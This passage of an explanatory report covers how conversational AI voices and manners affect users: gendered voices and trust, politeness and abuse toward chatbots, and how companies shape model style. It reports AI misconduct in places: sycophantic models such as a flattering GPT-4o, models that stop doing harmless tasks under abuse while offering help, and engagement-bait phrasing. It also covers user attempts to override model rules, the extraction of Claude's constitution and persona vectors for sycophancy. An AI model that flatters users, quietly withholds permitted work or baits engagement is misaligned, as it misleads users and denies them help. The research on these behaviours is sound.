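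In 2000 Lee, Nass and Brave tested obviously artificial male and female voices. Nass (2009) explains in *The Social Psychology of Handheld Devices* that people considered dilemmas, such as whether a student should ask her boyfriend to move out of their apartment while her parents visited. The computer recommended an option and gave its reasons, and people wrote their opinions on paper. They followed the "male" computer's suggestions significantly more often than the "female" computer's. In *Synthesize This*, Nass adds that women agreed more with the female voice and men with the male one.

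This experiment measured agreement with advice, which is closer to compliance than a competence rating is. But the dilemmas were imaginary and had no right answer, so people lost nothing by agreeing. The experiment therefore could not show whether a man's voice would lead people to accept bad advice.

*Synthesize This* also describes German drivers who demanded a recall of BMW's navigation system because they did not trust directions from a woman. BMW switched to a male voice. Nass, who advised BMW on its voice system, gives no figures for how many drivers complained, so the story shows little about drivers in general.

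### A repeat with newer voices

Jones and Zellou's *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024) adapted the 1997 experiment for 85 American students. A "TutorBot" read out ten facts on each of the two original topics while the same words appeared on screen. Each student heard a male voice on one topic and a female voice on the other. Both voices had an American accent for some students and a Castilian Spanish accent for the rest.

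The students then took a memory test and rated the tutor. The table gives the differences in ratings, in standard deviations, implied by the published estimates. A "stereotyped pairing" means a woman's voice on love or a man's voice on technology.

| Rating | American over Spanish accent | Male over female voice | Stereotyped over reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.44* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
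| Knowledge | 0.52* | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Helpfulness | 0.58* | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Likeability | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

*Statistically significant.

The voice's gender had no significant effect on any rating or on memory, though ratings for competence and helpfulness leaned towards the old stereotype. The design was weakest at testing that stereotype, because one group of students heard a woman on love and a man on technology, while the other group heard the reverse. The test therefore compared different students, and it would usually have detected an effect only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger. The result is evidence against effects as large as those reported in the 1990s, but it does not rule out a modest one.

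Accent mattered more. Students thought the Spanish-accented tutor was less competent, though they did not remember significantly fewer of its facts. The tutor's speech was captioned, so trouble understanding it is unlikely to explain the lower rating. But the experimenters used Spanish text-to-speech voices to read English, which may have sounded unnatural as well as foreign. A company that offers only standard American voices avoids these lower ratings, but its users don't get used to hearing expertise in other accents.

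### Other evidence on trust

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Jones and Zellou cite a 2020 study by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. National Geographic reports a study co-authored by the psychologist Chris Mayhorn in which people trusted a woman's voice more for advice about medication. In another test of health advice, people trusted a young man's voice more than a young woman's, though the effect was small.

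Studies of robots are no clearer. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review by Perugia and Lisy, includes two experiments from 2020 in which a robot's gender did not affect how competent or trustworthy it seemed. In a 2018 experiment, people resisted a robot's influence less when its gender matched their own, which fits the finding that people agreed more with synthetic voices of their own gender. Another review, *Gender and Robots* (2022), includes several small studies published without discussion of effect sizes. Neither review pools the results into a single estimate, so small real effects are hard to distinguish from chance.

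Children may respond more strongly. In *Children's responses to computer-synthesized speech in educational media*, Lee, Liao and Ryu divided 80 ten- and eleven-year-olds into eight groups by the child's gender, the voice's gender and whether the lesson was stereotypically male or female. The children applied gender rules to the synthetic speech, and this affected how much they trusted it and how much they learned. Each group had only ten children, so the finding needs to be tested in a larger study.

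### Gender, pitch and deference

A voice's gender is hard to separate from its pitch. Lee, Nass and Brave's synthetic woman spoke at 220 hertz and their synthetic man at 115, almost an octave lower. People may have agreed with the "man" because low voices sound confident. Reeves and Nass described an experiment that supports this idea. Listeners could see that six speakers were women, but the experimenters had altered their voices. When a voice sounded more masculine, listeners thought the woman had more drive and was better at reasoning and persuasion.

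Gender can also matter when a machine has no voice. In an experiment described by Trinity College Dublin (2025), people exploited AI agents that the researchers had labelled female. The agents had no voice, so the label alone must have influenced them. But exploiting a partner is different from ignoring its advice, so the result does not show that people would trust a female-labelled adviser less.

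Deference is separate from gender. The F-15's female voice gave orders such as "Pull up". Nass and the designers modelled BMW's male voice on a co-pilot who knows that the driver is in charge, so it made statements instead of giving commands and never said "I".

Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) studied deference without gender by randomly pairing 48 dominant or submissive people with a dominant or submissive computer. People recognised the computer's manner and responded to it as they would to a person with the same manner. The study tested the idea that people prefer others like themselves. If they do, a deferential assistant will please some users and irritate others.

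An experimenter could separate gender from deference by having a male and a female voice read the same two scripts, one assertive and one meek. The 1997 experiment and its 2024 repeat varied only the voice, so they cannot show whether people treat a meek woman's voice differently from a meek man's.

### "I'd Blush If I Could"

Critics of voice assistants object to pairing a female voice with a servile manner. The best-known criticism is *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report by UNESCO with the German government and the EQUALS coalition, which promotes women's participation in technology. The title is what Apple's Siri used to reply when a user called it a sexist name.

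Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana all began with female voices in the United States. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a count in which about 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. By April 2019, Siri's reply to the insult had changed to "I don't know how to respond to that". Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* traces the change to a 2017 investigation by the news site Quartz. The UNESCO report described the new reply as flatter but still submissive.

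UNESCO also claimed that the practice "reflects, reinforces and spreads gender bias", in an announcement reprinted by Ethical Marketing News as *First UNESCO recommendations to combat gender bias in applications using artificial intelligence*. The defaults are reasonable evidence that assistants reflect bias. To show that assistants also spread it, researchers would have to find that using one changes what people expect of women.

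Concern about gendered machine voices predates voice assistants. In 1983 the sociologist Steven Leveen complained in the *New York Times* that talking machines had women's voices in low-level service jobs and men's voices in higher-status work. He feared this would influence children's beliefs about which careers were open to them.

UNESCO and the companies also give different reasons for the female defaults. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO's report attributes them to the fact that hardly any women work in the teams that develop assistants. Amazon said customers had preferred Alexa's voice to the others it tested. *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said in 2014 that a female voice was the stronger choice for a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant".

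Both explanations could be true, and customers' preferences may rest on stereotypes. *Understanding the enhanced social presence of female virtual conversational agents* (2024) found in two studies that female agents gave customers a stronger sense of dealing with someone because they seemed more sociable. Competence did not explain the effect. A team with equal numbers of men and women could still choose a female voice if it relied on tests of what customers liked.

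### New defaults and ambiguous voices

Companies have since changed some of these choices. Microsoft added a male voice to Cortana, saying users had asked for one. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default. Apple also offers voices with features of African American English. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) reports that Apple added a gender-neutral option in 2022.

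These changes affect only an assistant's voice. A user who chooses a male voice for Siri may hear the same apologetic sentences. Whether the assistant responds deferentially to an insult depends on its script, which the company has to change separately.

Another approach is to use a voice that is hard to identify as male or female. The best-known example, Q, was promoted as "genderless". *Alexa, Google, Siri*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, cites research by Sutton (2020) in which people assigned a male or female gender to ambiguous voices anyway. If half the users hear such a voice as a man's and half as a woman's, the assistant no longer sounds female to everyone, but each user may still apply a gender stereotype to it.

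However, Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which some people regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else. People can also attribute gender to a machine without a voice. Trinity College Dublin notes that people typically think of ChatGPT as male, but tend to see it as female when a description emphasises abilities such as emotional support.

Gender-neutral design may also make a product less appealing. Reese describes a study in which people felt less attached to gender-neutral technology, including a self-driving car called Miuu. Attachment is a commercial benefit, but a car that inspires less of it may be just as safe, and people's trust in it may be just as appropriate.

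### Do assistants change attitudes to women?

Most of the experiments measure stereotypes that people bring to a machine, whereas UNESCO's claim is that the machine affects how people treat women. Nass, Moon and Green asked people to rate computers, as did Jones and Zellou, but neither team asked whether hearing the voices had changed what participants thought of women.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning households a male or female assistant that was either meek or firm. After several months, they could compare how much help household members expected from women and from men. If UNESCO is right, stereotypes should be strongest in the homes with meek female assistants, and the difference should be greatest among the heaviest users.

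Comparing people who set up Siri before and after Apple's 2021 change would be cheaper but would give weaker evidence. Attitudes to women may have shifted over those years for other reasons, and people who choose a female voice may already differ from those who choose a male one. Children would be the most important group to study, because Leveen's warning was about people still learning what jobs women do.

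## Does it matter whether people are polite or rude to machines?

Some people thank chatbots, and others swear at them or make sexual demands. The way people speak to machines could affect the answers they get, how they treat other people and, if machines ever have feelings, the machines themselves.

### What people report and what logs record

The share of people who say they are polite to AI depends on how the question is asked. In mid-2025 YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43 per cent regularly said "please" or "thank you". Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* puts the figure at 55.5 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 32.3 per cent in the United States. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American office workers, 86 per cent said they used these words with AI, but only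 27 per cent did so every time.

Records of conversations show how people behave, though few give an overall rate of politeness. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that customers' messages to human agents scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and formality than messages to assistants built on language models. In public chat logs from 2023, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz's *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users said "please" more often in their second message than in their first, and that "thank you" usually came in the last. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people first address the assistant as a machine and become more conversational once it has answered like a person.

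People were rude to chatbots before language models existed. *The Study of the Application of a Keywords-based Chatbot System*, which describes an early program for language learners, reports 304 negative comments and 217 positive ones across 1,256 internet addresses. The most common insult was that the program was stupid.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from the same 2023 collection that Schneider's group used. They combined a list of hostile phrases with an automatic content filter, then corrected for false alarms. They estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9 per cent of their messages. Attempts to override the model's rules made up about 0.35 per cent of messages, and sexual coercion about 0.32 per cent.

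The true rate could be much higher, because a check of only 29 messages that neither method had flagged found four missed cases. The conversations came from a site where people compare and test models, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Attempts to override the rules were most common in the first message, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on, which suggests growing frustration.

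### Does "please" improve the answer?

Language models might give worse answers to rude requests if they learned that pattern from human writing. In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked the prompts, the rudest of which in English called the model a "scumbag". The models answered more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions in each language.

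| Language | Model | Score with politest prompt | Score with rudest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 51.9 |
| English | GPT-4 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| English | Llama 2 70B | 55.1 | 28.4 |
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 19.6 |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Chinese | ChatGLM3 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Japanese | Swallow 70B | 38.2 | 33.3 |

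(The Chinese scores are low partly because the models answered only part of the test.)

Extreme rudeness hurt some models, but extra politeness did not steadily improve scores. In English, Llama 2 still scored 51.3 with the second-rudest prompt, so nearly all of its drop came between that prompt and the rudest one. It may have refused to answer some of the insulting prompts. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with the second-rudest prompt.

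A year later, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported the opposite effect. In ten runs with each tone, GPT-4o correctly answered an average of 80.8 per cent of 50 questions when they began very politely ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") and 84.8 per cent when they began very rudely ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). The difference of two questions was statistically significant. But repeating the same 50 questions shows only how consistently the model answers them, and another 50 might have given a different result.

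In a longer version of *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 and found that the gap had almost disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2 per cent on very polite prompts and 82.6 per cent on very rude ones. On a larger set of 570 questions, the scores were 81.0 and 81.2 per cent.

*Prompting Science Report 1*, by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school (2025), may explain why small tests disagree. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very hard science questions, asking each question 100 times with each wording. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often after "please" on one question, and 63 points more often after the order on another.

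Across all 198 questions, these differences cancelled out for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, "please" produced a significant gain on one of three measures, the share of questions it answered correctly more than half the time. Telling the models how to format their answers had a larger effect on how many questions they got right every time. Meincke and colleagues did not compare two equally polite wordings, so any small change in wording, whether or not it affected politeness, might have produced the same large swings on single questions.

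In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Rudeness significantly reduced the accuracy of the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects, but the effects mostly lost significance when the researchers pooled results across subjects.

Threats have no reliable effect either. In their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar added prompts that threatened to destroy the model. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) then tested the same four models again on 570 questions, with new wording for each tone and an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy with a threat minus accuracy with a neutral prompt, in percentage points.

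| Model | First test | Second test, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Three of the four effects changed direction in the second test. Threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had improved its answers in the first test, made them worse in the second.

Politeness also has inconsistent effects on measures of quality other than accuracy. Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages for qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts improved average scores by up to 11 per cent, but not in every language or model.

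Several of these tests date from 2026, but the models they name came out in 2025 or earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 overview, concludes that the link between tone and quality varies between generations of models. Users therefore have little reason to expect that either courtesy or insults will improve the answer to a single question. Some 2026 models do, however, respond to repeated abuse by stopping work.

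### Do manners carry over to people?

Parents may worry that a child who gives orders to a smart speaker all day will start giving orders to people. In 2018 Amazon and Google announced features that reward courtesy. Amazon's Alexa thanks children who say "please", and Google's Pretty Please feature compliments them. Neither company requires children to say "please" to get an answer.

In 2018, Michael Bonfert and colleagues had 20 adults use an assistant that turned down impolite requests. Participants said "please" significantly more often as a result, but many objected afterwards that an assistant had no right to demand politeness. The study does not show whether they also began to speak differently to other people.

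In 2021, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues tested whether children carry a habit learned from a machine into conversations with people. An on-screen character taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" when it spoke too slowly. Because "bungo" is a nonsense word, any child who used it with a person must have picked it up from the character. Most of the children tried it on their parents, usually as a joke about talking like a robot. They rarely used it when a researcher they had just met spoke slowly, and often waited patiently.

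The children could evidently tell which listener the habit suited. That is somewhat reassuring for parents, but in the experiment children used a new word deliberately, during a short session. Rudeness could spread more slowly, without children noticing.

In 2019, Nathan Burton and James Gaskin of Brigham Young University found no sign that the way adult students treated digital assistants affected how they treated people. Their evidence was correlational, so even a link could have arisen because considerate people are polite to everyone, including machines. To test whether machines change children's manners, researchers could switch on a digital assistant's reward for saying "please" in randomly chosen homes, then record how the children ask their parents and siblings for things.

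### How machines respond to abuse

An assistant can ignore an insult, joke about it, object, show sympathy or end the conversation. Siri used to answer a sexist insult with a joke. In 2018, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser sent sexual and bullying messages to a range of systems. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Some chatbots trained on conversations replied in ways a user could take as flirting, and some replied aggressively.

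In 2019 Cercas Curry and Rieser asked people to rate the appropriateness of machines' replies to abuse. Polite refusals did well with all groups of raters, but opinions of some other replies depended on the rater's age and how severe the abuse was. The raters were onlookers, and the person being abusive may judge the replies differently.

In a 2020 experiment by Hyojin Chin and colleagues, 98 participants insulted, threatened or swore at three voice assistants: one that avoided the subject, one that responded with empathy and one that retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two. Guilt might make people stop, but the experiment measured feelings, and the participants were abusive because the researchers had asked them to be.

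Assistants should probably not express sympathy by apologising repeatedly. In the 2023 logs, Zeng and colleagues flagged 3.2 per cent of users' messages as hostile after the assistant had apologised, compared with 1.7 per cent otherwise. Difficult conversations produce both apologies and anger, but a weaker link remained after they accounted for earlier hostility. More than half of the genuine apologies they checked only deflected the request. They recommend improving the answer instead of apologising again.

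In the same logs, the share of conversations in which users were flagged for harassment ranged from 0.5 per cent with one model to 7.2 per cent with another. Most of that variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so a model that receives more abuse is not necessarily provoking it.

Newer models differ in how they react when a user keeps abusing them during a harmless task. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 48 scripted conversations each, in English and Chinese. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, such as help with code, and escalated over five messages to sustained personal abuse.

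By the fifth reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in 24 of the 48 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, and Claude Fable 5 in none. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 cases and offered further help in all 48, but did visible work on the task in only 7. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44.

An abusive user could therefore lose the help of some models, even those that say they are still available. But the reply counts may overstate the loss, because a model that had already answered the question might have had little left to do by the fifth message. The abuse was also scripted, so the test could not show which response would calm a real person.

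### Models that end conversations

The models in that test could only write that they were leaving. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that it had given two of its models the ability to end a conversation. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the feature as available in Anthropic's consumer apps for "rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive user interactions".

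TechBriefly's *Claude AI gains ability to end harmful chats* (2025) quotes Anthropic's examples of such chats, which include requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable large-scale violence. Claude was to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. AI News' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* adds that Claude was not to end a chat if the user showed signs of self-harm or urgent danger. After a chat ended, the user could immediately open a new one or continue from an earlier message.

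The feature is therefore a weak punishment, and Anthropic gave a different reason for it. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude or any other language model has moral status, meaning interests that count for their own sake. In tests before release, Claude had consistently shown an aversion to harmful tasks. Anthropic presented letting Claude leave possibly distressing conversations as an easy precaution in case models can have welfare.

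The aversion is a pattern in Claude's behaviour that training could produce whether or not the model feels anything. The case for letting Claude end abusive conversations is that doing so has few drawbacks, which is plausible as long as models use the feature rarely and correctly. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, in The Decoder, describes a reporter's failed attempt to provoke Claude into ending a conversation.

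### Arguments for and against courtesy

Many people are polite to machines because they think it gets them better replies. In Britain, Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* found that 36 per cent thought politeness made a helpful reply more likely. In Knight's *Should you be polite to artificial intelligence?*, Eduardo Sandoval, a robotics researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggests that politeness helps because it encourages people to write clearly. If so, a blunt but equally clear request should work as well, and the experiments with single questions broadly support that.

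Others think about their own character. One office worker told Talker Research, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot". Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots, has made a similar argument, based on Kant's view that cruelty to animals hardens people towards one another. As a prediction about behaviour, this argument requires that people's manners towards machines affect how they treat each other, and the evidence for that is thin. Someone can also think contempt is a bad habit even if no person ever suffers from it. Sandoval accepts that machines cannot care how people address them, but compares courtesy towards them to looking after a car.

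Some people are polite to machines partly because they are thinking of the future. In another American poll, described in Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 39 per cent thought that people's past behaviour towards machines would one day be taken into account.

The usual practical objection to being polite to machines is that it is wasteful. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) points out that a closing "thank you" makes the model run again to compose a reply that nobody needs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2025 that users' politeness had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in electricity, but called the money well spent.

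When courtesy is part of a request, the length of the answer affects the cost more than the extra polite word does. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts produced answers about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than polite ones did, which added $0.000168 per prompt, or $168 per million prompts. Kumar and Dobariya found that GPT-4o's answers were shortest after a rude prompt, but that prompt also told the model not to "give any extra text", which a user could ask for politely.

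A more serious objection is that courtesy encourages people to think of machines as persons. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that treating robots as persons degrades real people and leads to poor decisions about who deserves resources and who is responsible for a machine's actions. But people can say "please" to a machine without thinking of it as a person. In the Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of Britons rejected the idea that AI can feel emotion, yet 67 per cent of those who used chatbots said they were polite to them at least sometimes.

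## Who decides how a conversational AI speaks, and by what means?

The company that trains a chatbot makes most of the decisions about how it speaks. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions, and users can pick from settings or ask for a different tone.

### Training, instructions and settings

A developer can train a model on examples of the style it wants, as Ibrahim and colleagues did to make models warmer, and can inspect every example. Training on people's preferences gives the developer less control, because the raters' tastes shape the model even when nobody has stated them.

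A company can give a model written instructions during training or afterwards. Anthropic trains Claude on a long description of the character it should have, which it calls a constitution. In late 2025, before Anthropic had published this text, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) explains that the text was not in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. The constitution is more than ten times as long as that prompt. A company can change a system prompt within minutes, as OpenAI did to restrain its flattering GPT-4o update, but a new constitution affects Claude only after more training.

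A menu of personalities usually works like a system prompt, by adding instructions that the user does not see. Because these can conflict with what the business or the user has asked for, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, ranks instructions. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the business's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of weak defaults. Most style rules are weak defaults, which a model can drop without an explicit request. For example, if a user asks for a realistic pirate, the model may swear even though the user didn't ask for swearing.

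OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model may infer the tone a user wants, but should depart from the truth only on explicit instructions, so that the user knows about the change.

### Persona vectors

Developers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs, as Ogasawara and colleagues did with warmth and sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the process. A developer supplies the name of a trait and a short description, and software then finds the matching direction in the model's activity:

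1. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid", and questions likely to bring out the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
3. As in the work by Ogasawara and colleagues, the software subtracts the model's average activity on answers without the trait from its average on answers with it. The difference is the persona vector.

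To change the model's manner, the developer adds a multiple of the vector at each step of writing:

new activity = old activity + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using a negative α to correct unwanted traits a model picked up during fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues tested vectors for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination (inventing facts) on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how far a model's activity pointed along each vector just before the model answered. This measurement predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.83. Much of the correlation came from differences between instructions that openly encouraged a trait and ones that discouraged it, so the vectors may be worse at detecting slight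 changes in ordinary conversation.

The researchers also used the vectors to detect side effects of training. When they fine-tuned the models on data with errors in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, the models often became more sycophantic, and their activity shifted along the sycophancy vector. Subtracting the vector after training reduced sycophancy but made the models less capable.

Adding the vector during training worked better. The vector already pushed the model towards sycophancy, so fitting the data required less change to the model itself. The researchers then removed the vector. They also used the vectors to screen real chat logs for examples that would make a model trained on them more sycophantic. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play were among those that stood out.

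According to the textbook, later researchers built ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and combined them to set several traits at once. A company could in principle offer users a slider for each trait. But a vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of answers used to build it, which may include more than the trait it is named after.

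### How ratings reward manner

Developers often judge a new model by whether people prefer its answers. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies quote in their publicity.

In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. The usual ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts which will win. They added a term for style:

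log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × style difference

For length, the style difference is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The division makes the difference relative to the answers' length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers estimated γ and the strengths together from the votes. They treated the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases the same way.

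Suppose, with invented numbers, two models are equally strong, one writes 600 words where the other writes 200, and γ is 0.6. The style difference is 0.5, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds, so the longer answer wins 57 per cent of the time. Without the style term, this advantage would count as greater ability in the ranking.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard questions, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

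Style control can overcorrect. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, which is a real merit, but the method would attribute part of that win to style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose experiments that vary length at random. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji count and emotional tone because newer models had become more expressive. These controls can also overcorrect if cheerful answers tend to be better.

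Other studies show more directly that raters can put manner ahead of accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters gave higher marks to answers with factual errors than to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for separate scores on accuracy and other qualities improved language models' judgements, but not significantly those of paid online raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and so did the programs that companies train to predict people's preferences.

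### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company organised it around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic set out its aims on 21 January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

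| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Act with care; most detailed rules on style removed | Care about users' long-term wellbeing |
| Candour | Be honest; take a side if asked, and otherwise be objective | Be tactful without giving up honesty; avoid deliberately vague answers |
| Flattery | Do not tell people what they seem to want to hear | Do not flatter, or encourage reliance that is not in the user's interest |
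| Deference | Point out what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them | Raise concerns, then respect the user's decision |

The two companies have similar aims. Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution, treats candour as a form of care. She told Axios (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026) that hard truths are acceptable but "shouldn't be harsh and mean".

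OpenAI's updated Model Spec covers deference at more length. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail its users, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but should not act as though they had already changed their mind.

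Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles for action with Anthropic's description of a character. OpenAI's rewrite widened the gap by removing "kindness" and "love humanity" along with other guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is more than a style. The objection is fair, since caring about people should change a model's advice as well as its tone. However, OpenAI kept "care" as one of its five values.

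A company's published aims do not guarantee that its models will follow them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models were already supposed to act like "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. Two months later OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, which *SpecEval* (2025) gives as an example of the gap between companies' specifications and their models. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models still did not fully follow the Spec.

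### The complaints about GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was curt and cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. Within days, paying users could choose GPT-4o again. On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that sycophancy had not increased in its internal tests.

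The complaints are weak evidence of what most users wanted, because satisfied users had little reason to post. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* gives a ranking based on users' choices and adjusted for length and formatting, in which the chat version of GPT-5 came first on 20 September. But OpenAI had made the model's tone warmer by then, and users comparing two answers are not judging a companion they have talked to for months. In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though only paying users could choose it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

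OpenAI has since given users more control. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), and OpenAI added Professional, Friendly and Candid in November 2025. By January 2026 users could also adjust warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI also keeps changing ChatGPT's default manner, which matters more if most people never open the settings. The same notes record that it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and "more measured and grounded in tone" three weeks later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on 29 October OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, so how ChatGPT spoke to people depended partly on what they paid.

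### Should users choose?

People want different things from a chatbot, and the same person may want blunt editing at one time and sympathy at another. OpenAI argues that weak defaults let it avoid paternalism. On this view, people who ask a chatbot to mock them are entitled to be mocked, and people who found GPT-4o comforting did not need a company to tell them it was too friendly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, a warm style did not significantly change a reply's influence, which also suggests that a choice of tone can be harmless.

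The objection is that people cannot easily see what they are choosing. Rathje and colleagues found that people can mistake validation for an unbiased view. Instructing a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, so a user who chooses a warmer tone may get more factual errors, and nothing on the screen would reveal them.

Companies may also profit from a conversational style that does not benefit users. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have an incentive to train models to validate users, because people like it. In March 2026 OpenAI said it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…", which users must send another message to resolve. OpenAI may not have intended these phrases, since training on ratings can produce habits that nobody planned. In the same month it restated a commitment not to optimise answers for revenue, or for time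 in the app that does not benefit the user. Outsiders can hardly check whether it keeps this commitment without knowing what it rewards in training.

The strongest evidence against letting users choose freely how an AI speaks concerns validation and accuracy, but the GPT-5 complainants mostly asked for friendliness. OpenAI's rule that tone may change freely but truthfulness may not is a sensible division if the models can follow it. Companies could test this and publish error rates and sycophancy scores for every personality they offer, so that users would know whether "Friendly" was less accurate than "Candid". Publishing the scores would also help give people the cues they need to judge accurately how far to trust a system, which is the aim that *Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design* (Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser, 2025) sets for designers.

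### Rules for companion chatbots

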